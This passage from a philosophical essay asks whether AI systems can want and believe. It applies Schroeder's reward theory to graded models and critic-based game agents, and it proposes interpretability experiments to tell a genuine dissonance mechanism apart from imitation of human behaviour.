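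But on Schroeder's theory, the *thought* of what someone wants must tend to produce the reward signal. In the training just described, a separate grader produces the signal after reading the answer. The model may represent a patient getting better, but that representation doesn't itself set off any reward. A defender could count the grader as part of the system, just as the dopamine system is part of the brain. Then the model and grader together might want something during training, but the released model, without the grader, would keep only the habits it had learned.

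Some game-playing agents fit the theory better. They contain a critic, which estimates how good the current position is. Suppose the critic rates the agent's chances at 0.4, and a move leads to a position that it rates at 0.9. The difference of 0.5 reinforces the move. Many neuroscientists think dopamine signals a similar difference between expected and actual reward. The agent's own representation of a position helps to produce its reinforcement signal, so the agent comes close to wanting to win while it is learning. If the developers switch off learning, it plays as well as before but, on Schroeder's theory, no longer wants to win. This result is strange but not chauvinistic, because it would apply equally to a Martian.

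### Matching the human pattern, imitating it or lacking it

A system might have an inner mechanism like the one that makes humans obey law 4. It might produce similar behaviour by another mechanism, because it learned the behaviour from human writing. Or it might not behave like humans in this respect at all. The main views about belief draw different conclusions from these outcomes:

| View | It has the human mechanism | It only imitates the behaviour | It lacks the pattern |
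|---|---|---|---|
| Human laws are strict requirements | It can have beliefs | It has no beliefs | It has no beliefs |
| Human laws only help us find the state that is belief | It has beliefs if it has that state | It has beliefs if it has that state | It has beliefs if it has that state |
| The outward pattern is enough | It has beliefs | It has beliefs if it infers and acts consistently | It has beliefs if it infers and acts consistently |
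| Generalised attitudes replace belief | It has models and goals | It has them if its states carry information and guide action | It has them if its states carry information and guide action |

Schwitzgebel would add to the third row that the system must have conscious experiences. Whether a system has the mechanism or only imitates the behaviour matters most to the strict human-centred view in the first row. On the other views, a model that never showed dissonance could be as good a believer as one that did.

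A system that learned from human text isn't necessarily just imitating it. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, not for having true beliefs, yet we have many true beliefs because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Similarly, a network trained to predict what people write might have developed something that works like human dissonance, if that helped it predict well.

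To find out, researchers would have to intervene on the network. They could have a model write an essay against an opinion it normally holds, and in other conversations show it the same essay under someone else's name. They could look for an internal state that appears only when the model wrote the essay. If they suppressed that state but left the essay in the transcript, and the model's opinion went back to normal, the state would be playing the role that discomfort plays in law 4. If the opinion still shifted, the text of the essay would be enough to explain the change.

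The model might still be using its knowledge of human behaviour to imitate a person who has just written an essay. So the researchers should also suppress the state and ask the model to predict how students will respond in a dissonance experiment. If it no longer can, the state is probably part of its knowledge of human psychology, and the model was probably imitating a person. If it predicts as well as before but no longer adjusts its own opinions, that is evidence that it has its own mechanism for adjusting them.

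A cleaner experiment would use a system like the self-taught warehouse robot, which had no human behaviour to copy. If the robot began to overrate whichever shelf it had freely chosen, even after the shelf collapsed, it couldn't have learned that bias from human writing.
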